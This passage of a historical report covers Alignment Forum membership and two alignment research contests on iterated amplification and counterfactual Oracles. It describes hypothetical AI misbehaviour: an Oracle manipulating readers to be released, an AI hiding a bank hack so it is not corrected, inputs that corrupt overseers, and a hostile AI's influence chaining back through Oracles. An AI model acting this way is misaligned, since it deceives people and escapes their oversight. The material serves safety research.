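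The FAQ also suggested that a post was suitable if its author would have raised the idea with a lab colleague or someone at a research workshop. This advice is useful to people who have such colleagues, but a newcomer working alone has to guess what researchers would find interesting.

A survey of people invited to the beta gives some idea of what that was. The 34 respondents rated types of post from 1 to 5. A 4 meant they wanted to see a post of that type every week or two, and a 5 meant they wanted that type to make up a third of everything they saw.

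| Type of post | Average rating |
|---|---|
| New theoretical alignment research | 4.4 |
| New alignment research using machine learning | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods and assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier work | 3.7 |
| Formal ideas with a doubtful link to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Forecasts about the arrival of general AI | 2.2 |
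| Technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |

Summaries are probably the easiest contribution for a beginner, and researchers wanted a fair number of them. They were less interested in forecasts, a popular topic among newcomers. The survey also asked whether the connection with LessWrong would make respondents contribute more or less. On a scale from 0 to 6, where 3 meant no difference, the average answer was 3.7, and only one person answered below 3. This suggests that researchers who accepted the invitation mostly did not mind sharing their discussions with the public, although those who did mind had less reason to fill in the survey.

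### How many people took part

*Welcome & FAQ!*, the updated guide that the team published in 2021, reports that several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by the Forum's third anniversary, or slightly less than two posts a day. The guide still gave the membership as 50 to 100.

These numbers show that people outside the membership did get their work onto the site. If "several hundred" means 300, at least two-thirds of the contributors were not members at the time of the count. Some of them may have written only on MIRI's old forum, whose posts the new site had absorbed, and others may have contributed a single comment. The figures are therefore a better measure of how many people contributed than of how much each person did.

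Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Forum and 28,252 from LessWrong. They reported growth from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, and found that most authors had written fewer than five. Some of the growth must reflect the opening of the Forum in 2018, which gave people a new place for work they might otherwise have posted elsewhere or left unpublished. *Researching Alignment Research* shows the yearly counts only in a chart, without printed numbers, so it does not provide exact totals for 2018 and 2019. Most authors may have written little because many people tried the site and few used it regularly, or because many had only just arrived.

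Reviews of the period do little to separate newcomers from professionals. *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review*, a summary of Rohin Shah's survey of two years of research, groups the work by topic. Another annual review, written for donors, compared each organisation's output with its budget. That is a sensible way to choose a charity, but individuals posting on their own had no budget to compare.

By 2022 the Forum was central to the field. About half of the respondents to a survey that year, quoted in *Unintentional AI safety research*, regarded it as their main platform for sharing research. The same article reports that 15,920 people submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2019. Even at the upper estimate of 100, the Forum's members were equal to about 0.6% of that number, so nearly everyone who might have had relevant expertise was outside the Forum.

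### Two days of writing

The easiest way to become a member was to attend the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area for mathematicians and programmers with a serious interest in alignment. In 2019 it lasted just over two weeks and included research with MIRI's staff. On 10 July 2018, the day the beta opened, the organisers gave everyone at the retreat a whole day to write up their ideas as posts.

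The 2018 programme produced 28 posts, up from about two the year before. Ben Pace of the LessWrong team, who had visited the participants and talked to them about what to write, said the aim was for them to be able to sit down and turn an idea into a post. Another writing day followed on 22 August 2019. Pace's *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (2019) and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (2019) list the posts, their authors and the number of comments, so the two days can be compared.

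| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 28 | 32 |
| Named authors | 24 | 25 |
| Median comments per post | 5 | 7.5 |
| Posts with no comments | 2 | 2 |
| Share of all comments on the three most discussed posts | 37% | 38% |

The 2019 column leaves out the announcement of the event. In *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #1*, Pace gave a slightly higher total of 34 posts. The comment counts include authors' own replies and comments readers added in later years, so they overstate how much feedback people received at the time.

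Not all the authors were new. In 2018, Garrabrant and Demski of MIRI wrote the two posts with the highest scores and the most comments. Alex Mennen, who had won an award in the prize's first round, also took part. CHAI's workshop notice from that August lists him and two other writers from the day, Evan Hubinger and Linda Linsefors, as MIRI interns. The writing day thus drew on people whom MIRI had already met and was considering or training for research. Their posts did not necessarily earn them the internships, because MIRI may have chosen them earlier.

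In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who was a participant and not on the staff, wrote the two posts with the highest scores. One was about how advanced AI might arrive, and the other was about the danger of agents rushing to make commitments before their rivals do. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) recommended both, along with work by Hubinger, Adele Lopez and John Wentworth. A mention there brought writers without a reputation to the attention of people who might never have looked through a list of 32 posts.

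The posts were often unfinished, partly by design. In 2018 one author published *Conceptual problems with utility functions* and, later the same day, a second attempt to explain the same point. In 2019 another began a post by defending an unfashionable view of decision theory, and realised near the end that AI researchers disagreed because they were asking how to program an agent, while the author had been thinking about how a person should choose. The author then wondered whether the post was still useful. Pace praised it in *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #2* as an example of someone thinking the question through, and expected to link to it in future. A journal would have had no reason to publish it, but it may help other beginners who start from the same assumption.

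Readers also complained that they couldn't digest so many posts published at once. LessWrong normally received five or six posts a day, as Pace noted in his announcement of the 2019 event, so the first writing day had produced about five days' worth. One reader suggested warning participants to expect fewer replies than usual, so they wouldn't be discouraged. The same reader kept switching between posts, felt anxious about welcoming new people properly, and had to force out comments that would normally have come naturally.

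Pace agreed that spreading the posts out would have been better, but the retreat was nearly over. He also thought that many participants were nervous about publishing and that waiting would make it harder, as it does with an email one is worried about sending. Instead, he promoted a few posts at a time in the roundups over the following weeks. The roundups attracted both readers and corrections. When he confused Hubinger's conditions for a safe system with Christiano's, Hubinger pointed out the mistake and Pace fixed it.

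### Members as curators

The closed membership led to a public argument in 2021. Peter Hase, who had published safety research at an AI conference, spent several months with Owen Shen summarising 70 papers on interpretable machine learning, the study of how trained models reach their outputs. Their work appeared on the Forum that April, but Hase was not a member. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, he wrote that the moderators had refused him after a long and opaque process. He had applied through the form and expected an answer, not knowing that the team did not usually reply.

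A moderator apologised for how Hase's requests had been handled. They had gone through an intermediary to a team member who did little work on the Forum and treated them as casual chat. But he defended the policy, and wrote under Hase's post that the team was very unlikely to accept almost any application. He objected to Hase's comparison because members choose which outside work appears on the Forum, which he thought made them more like a journal's editors or a conference's committee than its authors. Few people can become editors, but anyone can submit a paper, and he compared that to posting on LessWrong, which was open to anyone. People who posted there would also get comments immediately, which most journals don't offer.

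This comparison explains why the team was cautious about invitations, but it omits that members could publish their own posts and join any discussion without asking anyone. Hase replied that this was the access he had meant. Outsiders had to post on LessWrong and hope that a member noticed. Hase thought other researchers would be put off to hear that the way into a safety forum was through a site about rationality. He had found it easier to get a paper into a conference, and he warned the team against seeming like an old boys' club.

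The moderator's assessment of Hase partly supported this warning. He called the post Hase wrote with Shen great, but said Hase would need more highly relevant papers or excellent references. He conceded that the moderators might have a blind spot. Researchers who study the inner workings of models could publish in ordinary computer-science venues, so he had not followed much of their work, and he said he might later feel silly for turning Hase down. A small group that admits people based on work it knows and trusts will tend to miss good work in areas it doesn't follow, however fair its members try to be.

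Hase also suggested a trial membership or a separate channel for new people. The moderator thought people would be angrier about losing access after a trial than about never having had it, and recalled his own frustration after internships that did not lead to jobs. Splitting the Forum from LessWrong might leave the Forum with too few readers to survive. He estimated that explaining every decision would take two or three full-time staff, and he was already struggling to manage his team. But he received only one or two requests a month to consider a particular post and said he could handle ten times as many, so the easiest improvement was to tell people they could make such requests.

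The team went further that August, although the moderator had been wary of a submission queue. Anyone could now submit a post or comment directly to the Forum. It would appear on LessWrong immediately, and the team would decide within three days whether to accept it on the Forum too, explaining any rejection in at least one sentence. This met Hase's request for a more active role without enlarging the membership. *Welcome & FAQ!* tells professionals that even very good alignment work may not be enough, and that an invitation is likely only after several members are excited to see someone's work. An independent board, mostly representatives of the main alignment organisations, oversees major decisions. No later version seems to have replaced these rules.

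The queue did not end the complaints. One LessWrong user found the choice of posts for the Forum haphazard and feared that their profile there would give visitors a misleading picture of their work. Another thought the Forum's threshold was so high that LessWrong had become the real alignment forum. The second description fits newcomers' experience, since their work could appear on LessWrong without delay and specialists were most likely to come across it there.

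Letting more people into the Forum, as critics of closed membership wanted, would not have ensured that posts were checked. The team presented public voting and commenting as a form of peer review, and at its best this was faster and more useful than the usual kind, as when Demski criticised Turner's method in detail. But nobody had a duty to read a post, let alone check its proofs. Two posts from each of the two writing days received no comments, and a post could score highly because readers enjoyed it, even if none of them had tested it. *An Alignment Journal*, which proposed a peer-reviewed journal for the field, described peer review as a crucial public good. It asked for volunteers to write, review and edit, and sent readers to LessWrong to discuss the idea.

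## Two contests with narrower questions, 2018–2019

In March 2018, Paul Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach to alignment was doomed. In the summer of 2019, Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an Oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. Each contest concerned one specific proposal that entrants knew in advance, whereas the AI Alignment Prize had accepted any novel idea about alignment.

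### How iterated amplification works

Christiano called his approach iterated amplification. It tackles the problem that people can't reliably grade an AI's answers to questions that are too hard for them. *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, defines amplification as enhancing an overseer's abilities so that they can deal with tasks beyond any single overseer. Christiano's method repeats three steps:

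1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of a model, and combines their answers.
2. A new model learns to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together, but works faster. Researchers call this distillation.
3. The person goes back to the first step with copies of the new model, which can take on harder pieces.

Suppose the person always splits a question into five and every imitation is perfect. After one cycle, the new model imitates the work of 5 copies of the original. After two cycles it imitates the work of 25, and after ten, about 9.8 million. The person only has to divide a question and combine the answers. Christiano compared this to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by looking some moves ahead, training a network to predict the result of that search, and then using the predictions to search further.

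He hoped that a model trained this way would still be trying to help people after many cycles. He also wanted it to cost little more than an unsafe model trained by standard methods, and the extra cost to become a smaller share of the total as models became more capable. He said someone could qualify for the prize by showing that the safe model would always cost twice as much.

Entrants had until 20 April to post a link in the comments, and could submit work they had already published. Christiano knew of many possible problems, so he wanted people to consider the natural fixes for a problem and show why these would fail too. When a commenter asked how anyone could show that no solution existed, he linked to earlier posts and comments that had changed his mind. None used heavy mathematics, and he said an informal argument would be enough.

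### Three criticisms of one safeguard

All three winning entries were about the same part of the plan. William Saunders received $2,000 for *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which explained a constraint he thought readers could easily miss. Amplification uses many copies of an overseer, and a message that corrupts one copy, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, could spread to the rest. Christiano therefore proposed that each overseer see only inputs from a set small enough to check for attacks in advance. He guessed that a set of 100 million inputs would probably be safe and one of 10^30 would not. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 100 million two-word phrases, so an overseer under the safer limit sees very little at a time.

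Saunders had previously imagined someone who could spend up to a day on a question, reading whatever seemed relevant and using common sense. With so few possible inputs, someone could list the person's response to each one and use the list instead of the person. Anyone who doubts that many copies of such a list could do a task together should therefore doubt that this version of amplification could. This version would also require people to work out explicitly, in advance, how to reason about difficult decisions.

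Christiano based a partial answer on a game he had played, in which two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of a picture. One might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then support this with a claim about the lines that form the left ear. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, which suggests that overseers who each see a tiny piece could together recognise a whole image. Saunders still became more nervous about the approach. He warned readers not to credit a single approach with both the intuitive appeal of the version whose overseer is well informed and Christiano's confidence in the restricted version. Christiano classed the entry as a clarification, not a new observation.

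Wei Dai won $5,000 for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the discussion around it. Here corrigibility meant, roughly, being helpful to users and keeping them in control. Dai started with translators, who know more about a language than they can explain and can use this knowledge only when they see a whole sentence. He thought people's sense of how to be helpful probably works the same way. If a manager asks an assistant to get rid of some old files the day before an audit, a person who sees the whole request would check what the manager meant, while a group of overseers who each see two words might just delete the files.

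Dai then considered an obvious fix, having the AI learn about language and helpfulness from outside sources, including other people. He argued that if the small parts contribute only literal obedience, an ordinary learning system could use the same sources without those parts. The original dilemma would also return, because long exchanges might corrupt the outsiders and short ones would lose what the outsiders know. By showing why the fix would fail, Dai gave the kind of argument Christiano had asked for. Other writers still found the post useful years later, and a 2024 series on corrigibility linked to it.

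In the exchange that followed, Dai asked about an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. He said the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the theft because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thought Dai's concerns were mostly about whether the AI would be competent enough, and Dai added a note to his post saying that he had used the term "corrigibility" differently from Christiano. Dai's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect misunderstandings than to expect an AI that resists correction.

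Eric Langlois received $3,000 for one point in a comment. He argued that protecting each part of a system from dangerous inputs may not protect the whole, because a system of simple parts can often carry out any computation. For example, a thousand clerks could each read one symbol, look up a rule and pass on another symbol. With suitable rules, they could together run any program written into their first message, including a harmful one, without any clerk seeing anything suspicious. A real example from computer security is return-oriented programming, in which attackers make a program do what they want by controlling the order in which pieces of its existing code run.

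Langlois recognised that a system built this way need not be able to run every program, but he suspected that any version useful for general questions could. He credited Saunders with the further point that an attack may be harder to detect if nobody sees much of the input, so the safeguard could make each part safer but the whole less secure. Langlois did not show how likely a harmful input would be or how easily an attacker could find one. Christiano described the point as an intuition pump, an example that makes a conclusion easier to believe without proving it.

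### Good objections that did not win

Armstrong lost this contest, although he was an established researcher. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) argued that a strong form of corrigibility makes no sense unless the AI fully understands human values, and is redundant if it does. Christiano replied that if a useful concept of this kind existed, nobody had yet defined it precisely.

Another entrant argued that errors would accumulate because each model has to recognise questions too hard for it and pass them down to an earlier one. If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in a chain of ten models is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With a hundred models it is about 63%. Christiano answered that his method breaks hard questions into simpler pieces and doesn't usually hand them to weaker models. But he accepted the underlying problem that developers need a guarantee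 about questions they can't yet sample, and he thought that training a model never to make the worst mistakes might be the riskiest part of the scheme.

Other entries addressed a proposal other than Christiano's. One objection, apparently from Alexey Turchin, was that people don't have consistent values for an AI to infer from their behaviour. Christiano replied that his method didn't involve inferring them.

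### Two ways to ask an Oracle

Armstrong's contest built on an earlier paper with Xavier O'Rourke, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). The paper started from the danger that a very capable Oracle might choose answers that manipulate its readers into releasing it. Even a harmless-looking forecast can influence events. An Oracle rewarded for correct predictions has an incentive to make predictions that come true because people believe them.

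A counterfactual Oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. If someone asks it what a company's share price will be in a month, there is a small chance that a device hides the answer from everyone, and software scores it a month later against the actual price. Otherwise the Oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads the answer. The Oracle therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers, but it still has a reason to answer well in case the device hides the answer.

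The scoring rule has to reward honest estimates. One option is to subtract the square of the error. If the price is equally likely to be $100 or $200, an answer of $150 always has a squared error of 2,500. An answer of $100 has a squared error of either 0 or 10,000, which averages 5,000, so the Oracle does best by giving the average price.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 and received a prediction of 6 therefore made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An Oracle rewarded for accuracy when people read its predictions would do best to predict 10.5 for that company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual Oracle learned to predict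 6. Its error fell to zero when nobody read its predictions, but not when people did. To avoid self-fulfilling prophecies, users have to accept predictions about a slightly different world, in which nobody reads them.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram to make the same point about incentives. The actual state of the world no longer affects the reward, so the Oracle has no reason to influence that state. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers go unread only in the imagined world the machine uses for planning.

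A low-bandwidth Oracle chooses from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. It might have to name which of 1,000 companies will see its shares rise most in a week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested a reward of (1,000 − rank) ÷ 999, which gives 1 for the best performer, about 0.9 for the hundredth and 0 for the last. People read this Oracle's answer, so it can still influence the outcome, for example if investors buy the shares it names, but the short list limits the harm this can do.

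The method also works for questions without an exact measure of success. To find a promising safety project, a funder can fund two teams for a year, one picked by the Oracle and one picked at random. The Oracle earns its reward if the funder then judges that its team did better. Armstrong gave this example in *Contest* (2019) and asked readers to improve on it.

### The Oracle contest's awards

Armstrong set aside $350 for the best question to each type of Oracle and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* lists these awards:

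| Winner | Contribution | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | Questions for a counterfactual Oracle | $350 |
| Wei Dai and William Saunders | Questions for a low-bandwidth Oracle, on finding crimes and on criticising plans | $350 together |
| Vladimir Slepnev | The "bucket chain" flaw | $150 |
| Evan Hubinger | Using an Oracle for iterated amplification | $50 |
| Paul Christiano | A critique of Hubinger's idea | $50 |
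| Gurkenglas | Using an Oracle to find out how predictable history was | $25 |
| romeostevensit | An outline of issues concerning Oracles | $25 |

One of Dai's questions asked a counterfactual Oracle to predict the best Alignment Forum posts from some future period. If nobody read the prediction, software would compare it with the posts researchers wrote. If people did read it, they would get research similar to what they would have produced themselves, but earlier. Armstrong thought the most useful approach was to have the Oracle report what people would have achieved had they done the work.

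Saunders adapted the method to choose projects. His Oracle would choose from a list of ways to look for faults in a plan for aligned AI. People would spend equal time on its choice and on one picked at random, then reward the Oracle if its choice proved more useful.

Slepnev found his flaw while working on an entry of his own. He suggested asking an Oracle to predict the message people would want to send back from a week in the future. If a hostile AI took control during that week in the world where nobody read the answer, it could write the message, and people in the present would receive advice from a hostile AI that nobody had built yet.

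Overlapping Oracles would extend the danger much further. Suppose people consult a new Oracle every week and a hostile AI takes over in week 52. The Oracle in week 51 predicts the AI's message, and people read it and let it influence what they write. The Oracle in week 50 predicts what they write, and so on, until the AI's influence reaches back to week 1. Armstrong and O'Rourke had already warned against asking a second Oracle the same question after a device hid the first one's answer. Slepnev showed that Oracles asked different questions could also form a chain.

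He first concluded that nobody should use Oracles that could give long answers. In the discussion, he accepted that this was too sweeping, and that the chain would break if people stopped using all Oracles for a week whenever a one-week Oracle's answer went unread. The pause would still not protect them from a hostile AI that appeared within that week. The danger also depends on whether such an AI would act in its own world to gain control in another.

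Hubinger's entry connected the two contests. When nobody read the Oracle's answer to a question, a person would answer the question with the Oracle's help on smaller questions, and software would reward the Oracle for matching the person's answer. Dai worried that the Oracle might choose its answers to the smaller questions to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Hubinger considered rewarding the Oracle only when its answers to all the smaller questions also went unread. Dai replied that people would then have to do all the work themselves. If every question led to three more, the tenth level alone would contain 3^10 = 59,049 questions. Christiano thought they should ask which models training would select, instead of speculating about the incentives of an ideal Oracle.

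### Misunderstandings and a slow verdict

In *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*, posted a few days before the deadline, Armstrong (2019) wrote that some entrants "clearly didn't understand" how the Oracles worked. One person wanted a low-bandwidth Oracle to explain why nobody has found alien life, and another asked what the first self-replicating molecule on Earth was. The answers could be short enough, but the entrants hadn't given a way to score them by the end of a fixed period. Without such a score, the Oracle has no incentive to give the right answer. One entrant's promise to reward an Oracle once humanity had become too powerful for it to harm had the same fault.

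The instructions were partly responsible. Armstrong added the requirement to state a time limit and a scoring method only after he had seen some answers. He then posted model entries and pointed individual entrants to the new rule, so they could correct their mistakes before the deadline. Several entrants whose ideas did not win a prize still followed the format. One proposed having the Oracle predict how a citizens' assembly would vote on a law, and scoring it by how many votes it got wrong.

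Christiano announced his results 18 days after his deadline. Armstrong's contest closed on 31 August 2019, but he did not announce the winners until 17 June 2020, almost a year after launching it, and he apologized for the delay. Newcomers therefore could not cite an award from his contest in applications during the winter of 2019–2020.

### Whether narrower questions helped newcomers

Both contests made it easier to take part. Langlois won with a comment, even though another reader pointed out that its second argument seemed to rest on a misunderstanding. Langlois had assumed that the first model must learn the person's values, whereas Christiano wanted it to learn corrigibility and find out about values later. An entrant who had to present a complete approach to alignment would have found it harder to separate the good idea from the mistaken one. Christiano also won money in the Oracle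 contest for criticism alone, after Dai had suggested that future contests reserve some prize money for comments.

But winning still took a lot of background knowledge, especially in the 2018 contest. Christiano admitted that he had not explained his ideas clearly, and entrants had to piece them together from blog posts and discussions. Even Dai and Saunders misread the same example in one of his posts, and Dai guessed that it had confused over 80% of readers. Saunders wrote that Dai's comments had been particularly useful to him. Both men were already discussing Christiano's ideas, while someone who arrived in March had six weeks to catch up.

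If Dai and Saunders split their joint award equally, Dai won $5,525 (50%) of the $11,000 paid in the two contests, and Saunders won $2,175 (20%). Dai's success doesn't show how much familiarity mattered, because he may have had better ideas. The Oracle contest also let people enter as often as they liked, which helped anyone who could produce several good questions.

The results pages don't give affiliations, so the newcomers' share is uncertain. It ranges from none of Christiano's money, if neither Langlois nor Saunders was a newcomer in 2018, to half, if both were. Half would be twice the share that possible newcomers won in the AI Alignment Prize. In the Oracle contest, Dai, Slepnev, Christiano and Hubinger, all well known on LessWrong by 2019, won $775 of the $1,000, again assuming an equal split. Newcomers therefore won at most $225, including $175 that went to Saunders, who had won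 an award the year before.

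## Why people entered and why entries fell: testimony and research on contests

After the prize's first results, the LessWrong user alexei asked the winners whether they would have written their entries anyway and how much the money had motivated them. The replies, and comments from the following year, are the best evidence of what the prize changed. Only a few people answered, and most of them were winners who had reason to be grateful. Nobody surveyed the entrants, although one commenter suggested it at the end.

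### What people said the prize changed

Scott Garrabrant gave alexei the clearest answer. In the comments on cousin_it's first results, he wrote that *Goodhart Taxonomy* had been in his drafts folder for months, about a fifth written, and that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. He also thought that finishing it had started him writing in public and led to the posts he had published since. MIRI already employed Garrabrant, so the prize did not bring him into the field, but it did get him to publish an idea that other researchers still use.

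Vanessa Kosoy similarly wrote, under cousin_it's final announcement, that without the prize she would probably not have written the essay on her research agenda, or would have written it much later. The essay won $7,500. She rarely liked to publish anything without a substantial theorem, which she attributed partly to good reasons and partly to her own motivation, but an essay seemed suitable for this contest. In hindsight she thought the essay would have been worth her time even without the prize. She would presumably have kept proving theorems anyway, so the effect of the contest was that more people could follow her work.

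The two awards came to $12,500, or 21% of the money paid. If Garrabrant's new habit also produced the posts that won him $4,000 in the second round, the share rises to 28%. Most of the other winners didn't say, which isn't evidence either way. Alexander Turner's account suggests other causes, since he developed whitelisting for an internship application and wrote the sequel because of Abram Demski's criticism.

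Garrabrant and Kosoy were both professionals. SilentCal, who described himself as a random amateur reader, left the comment closest to what the organisers had hoped for, saying the prize had spurred him to put some effort into alignment. He was confident that the money had nothing to do with it. He didn't credit the offer of feedback either, because he expected to get feedback on anything worthwhile he posted on LessWrong anyway. He guessed that people like him took the prize as a sign that serious researchers wanted their input.

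The original rules made little impression on SilentCal. He took notice only when he saw the list of winners, possibly because he had once argued with one of them on LessWrong and had come to think of that person as an equal. A list of winners can therefore encourage people as well as intimidate them, depending on whether they recognise anyone on it. SilentCal had only just begun the effort he described in his comment, and he never won an award.

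Charlie Steiner's case shows how such effort can disappear from the record. When Slepnev invited him to enter the second round, Steiner replied that he would hurry a little with his reading on reference, the philosophical question of how words come to stand for things. He joked that this was the prize working as intended. Near the deadline he reported that the reading had not been useful, even as a starting point, and that he had nothing to submit. A prize for finished work pays nothing for honest attempts that fail, which are common in research.

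### Comments, recognition and money

John Maxwell thanked the judges for his $2,000 and wrote that thoughtful comments on his work could be "almost more rewarding than money". He asked people to comment on the entries they read. Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team regretted not commenting more. He could read an ordinary post over lunch, but the entries were so long and serious that he felt he had to set aside a solid block of time for each. Entrants may have received fewer of the replies they wanted because they took such care over their work.

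Tom Everitt accepted first prize in the second round in a comment on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement. He wrote that recognition mattered more than the money and credited Maxwell with the remark, but Maxwell had been talking about discussion. The judges can recognize only a few entrants, while any reader can discuss an entry, including a losing one.

The two men had already won money when they said it didn't matter, but the size of the average payment supports them. A member of the LessWrong team explained under the final results that he had never entered because he expected to need about a month to produce anything that could win. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours. The average payment per entry was under $375 in the first round, or roughly $2.30 an hour, and $2,000 in the last, or $12.50 an hour. Even the higher figure is a poor wage for anyone qualified to do the work.

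Winners did better. If Turner's "few months" on whitelisting were twelve weeks at five to ten hours a week, and the sequel took him about 13 hours, his first award, which he could not have counted on when he started, paid between $19 and $34 an hour.

Historical research on prizes also suggests that recognition can matter more than cash. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied the awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered for new farm technology between 1839 and 1939. The prizes attracted many more competitors and seem to have improved the quality of patents at the time, and medals had a larger effect than money. However, the Society was a famous national body, and manufacturers could show its medals to customers. The Alignment Prize's organisers, two bloggers and a researcher at OpenAI, had much less prestige to offer.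 One of them, apparently Slepnev, wrote in the final thread that the real solution was to offer more prestige, but that this was hard "unless you have a stash of it somewhere".

### The argument over a 67-page paper

The main argument about the prize's purpose began when a reader objected to paying Everitt for a 67-page paper that was already under way.

Christiano, who almost certainly wrote the fullest reply, opposed any test of whether work would have happened without the prize, because it would push winners to exaggerate the prize's effect on them. He expected their claims to make the real effect harder to judge, and he already wished people felt less pressure to make them. His long-term goal was a world that consistently funded good alignment work.

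One commenter compared the problem to training a forecaster. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. But someone who answers "50%" to a long run of coin-toss questions is perfectly calibrated and gives no useful information, so it is better to reward overall accuracy and monitor calibration separately. Similarly, the commenter thought a prize should reward output as a whole rather than the part of it that the prize caused. Another commenter pointed out that if the prize was meant to raise the standing of alignment work, it did not matter whether it had motivated the winners, as long as people trusted the judges to choose the most useful entries.

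A more sympathetic reader thought an ideal prize would select for both usefulness and counterfactual effect, and that it would be worth spending an hour or two looking for a way to do this. Someone replied that this paper was clearly on the wrong side of any reasonable line. When an organiser asked how a rule could express that, the reply was that no rule should, and that prizes should have as few written rules as possible and leave the rest to the judges, because entrants will aim at whatever the rules measure. Garrabrant had won the previous round for describing that problem.

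Christiano was right that nobody could have applied such a test fairly. But an effect can matter even if it is hard to measure, and paying for the best work regardless of what prompted it sends most of the money to people who already have salaries.

One reader repeated that complaint in a comment on the final results. The reader had come to think that entering wasn't worth the bother, because most of the winners would be people of some prestige "who would have done their work anyway". The reader thought the prize had failed after the first round and become a payment for the best alignment work of the previous few months, and had stopped thinking about it until the announcement that it was over. Another person had considered writing more to compete for the money but did no extra work.

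One commenter defended the awards to top researchers as an investment. The commenter conceded that paying them for work they would have done anyway was, taken alone, clearly a waste of money, but wrote that the aim was to change people's expectations over a longer period. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, they will win at first. Others will prepare for months only once they believe the money will still be there when they finish, and that might take more than a year of prizes. In the commenter's view, expecting important new work from unknown people within about six months assumed both that alignment was quite tractable and that the ability to make progress on it was common.

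The commenter therefore wanted organisers to promise several rounds in advance, but admitted that this would require a lot of money and trust. The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize, which lasted 14 months, announced it one round at a time, so they never tested the idea.

A different proposal was to split the prize in two. One half would be a conventional honour intended to raise the field's prestige. The other would run continuously and pay out whenever an entry reached a set standard, minus any salary, grant or other prize the winner had already received for the work. If an entry was worth $5,000, a researcher who had earned $4,000 while writing it would get $1,000, and an unpaid student would get the full amount. This mostly avoids questions about motives, because judges can check a salary more easily than what someone would have done without the prize, but they would still have to decide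 how much of an annual salary paid for a particular essay.

### Five explanations for the decline

Most people who entered the first two rounds clearly did not come back, even allowing for those who submitted several pieces.

Slepnev attributed the early interest to novelty. Mowshowitz had worried about the same thing as early as March 2018, when entries to the second round were running behind the pace of the first, and he thought the organisers hadn't publicised the larger prize pool well enough. A related explanation, which nobody in the threads suggested, is that people had used up their old drafts. Garrabrant and Berick Cook both entered ideas they'd had before the contest began. A backlog like this would make a first round unusually large even if enthusiasm never changed.

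The organisers had suspected that the windows were too short. The first round was open for 59 days and received almost five entries a week. The fourth was open for 170 days and received about one every two and a half weeks. The limit of one entry per person accounts for some of this difference, but the longer window didn't stop entries from falling. One person who missed the last deadline, even with five and a half months, had been hoping to compete in the next round and suggested holding the contest once every two years.

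One commenter under the final results suggested that about 30 people who wouldn't otherwise have tried alignment research had entered early, then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to produce. That figure is the first round's entries minus the last round's, not a count of people. But the commenter had felt the same way in the second round and would probably have stopped if the prize had been the only motivation. Others thought the prospect of competing with experienced professionals had put people off.

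The organisers may have unintentionally strengthened this effect. They published only the winners, and when Cook asked for feedback on losing entries, Ben Pace advised people to study the winning ones in detail. This was sensible advice for someone close to the required standard, but it left beginners comparing their rough first attempts with *Goodhart Taxonomy*, without ever seeing those of other beginners.

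### What a beginner could expect to win

The remaining explanations are too little money and too little prestige. The payments seem to be evidence against the first, because the average per entry rose in every round while entries fell. The table compares this average with what someone could have forecast at the time by dividing the guaranteed pool by the previous round's entries. It also shows what possible newcomers won, including Turner's awards in the last two rounds, and the average per newcomer if we assume, for illustration, that three-quarters of all entries came from newcomers.

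| Round | Average paid per entry | What someone could have forecast | Won by possible newcomers | Per newcomer, on the assumption above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under $375 | no earlier round | $4,000 | about $130 |
| 2 | $405 | $250 | $1,000 | about $36 |
| 3 | $833 | $270 | $2,500 | about $280 |
| 4 | $2,000 | $833 | $7,500 | $1,000 |

With a fixed pool, the average rises when fewer people enter. The $2,000 is therefore largely a result of the decline. People deciding whether to enter couldn't have known about it, because they didn't know how many rivals they would have or that the organisers would pay double the guaranteed amount. Entries fell most sharply between the second and third rounds, when the forecast hardly changed.

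An average also hides differences in entrants' chances of winning. Four of the ten entries in the last round won, or 40%. Suppose that three of the ten came from established researchers who each had a 90% chance. They would win 2.7 of the four awards on average, leaving 1.3 for the other seven entrants, who would each have about a 19% chance. If a beginner could realistically hope only for one of the $2,500 awards, their expected prize would be about $460, less than a quarter of the average.

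The figures for newcomers fit the complaint about polished winners better than the average does. Someone deciding whether to enter the third round could see that unaffiliated people had won $4,000 in the first round and only $1,000 in the second. Turner's success came later, and without him newcomers would have won nothing in either of the last two rounds. But nobody knows how many newcomers entered, and there were only a handful of awards, so we can't tell whether their chances really changed or the results were luck.

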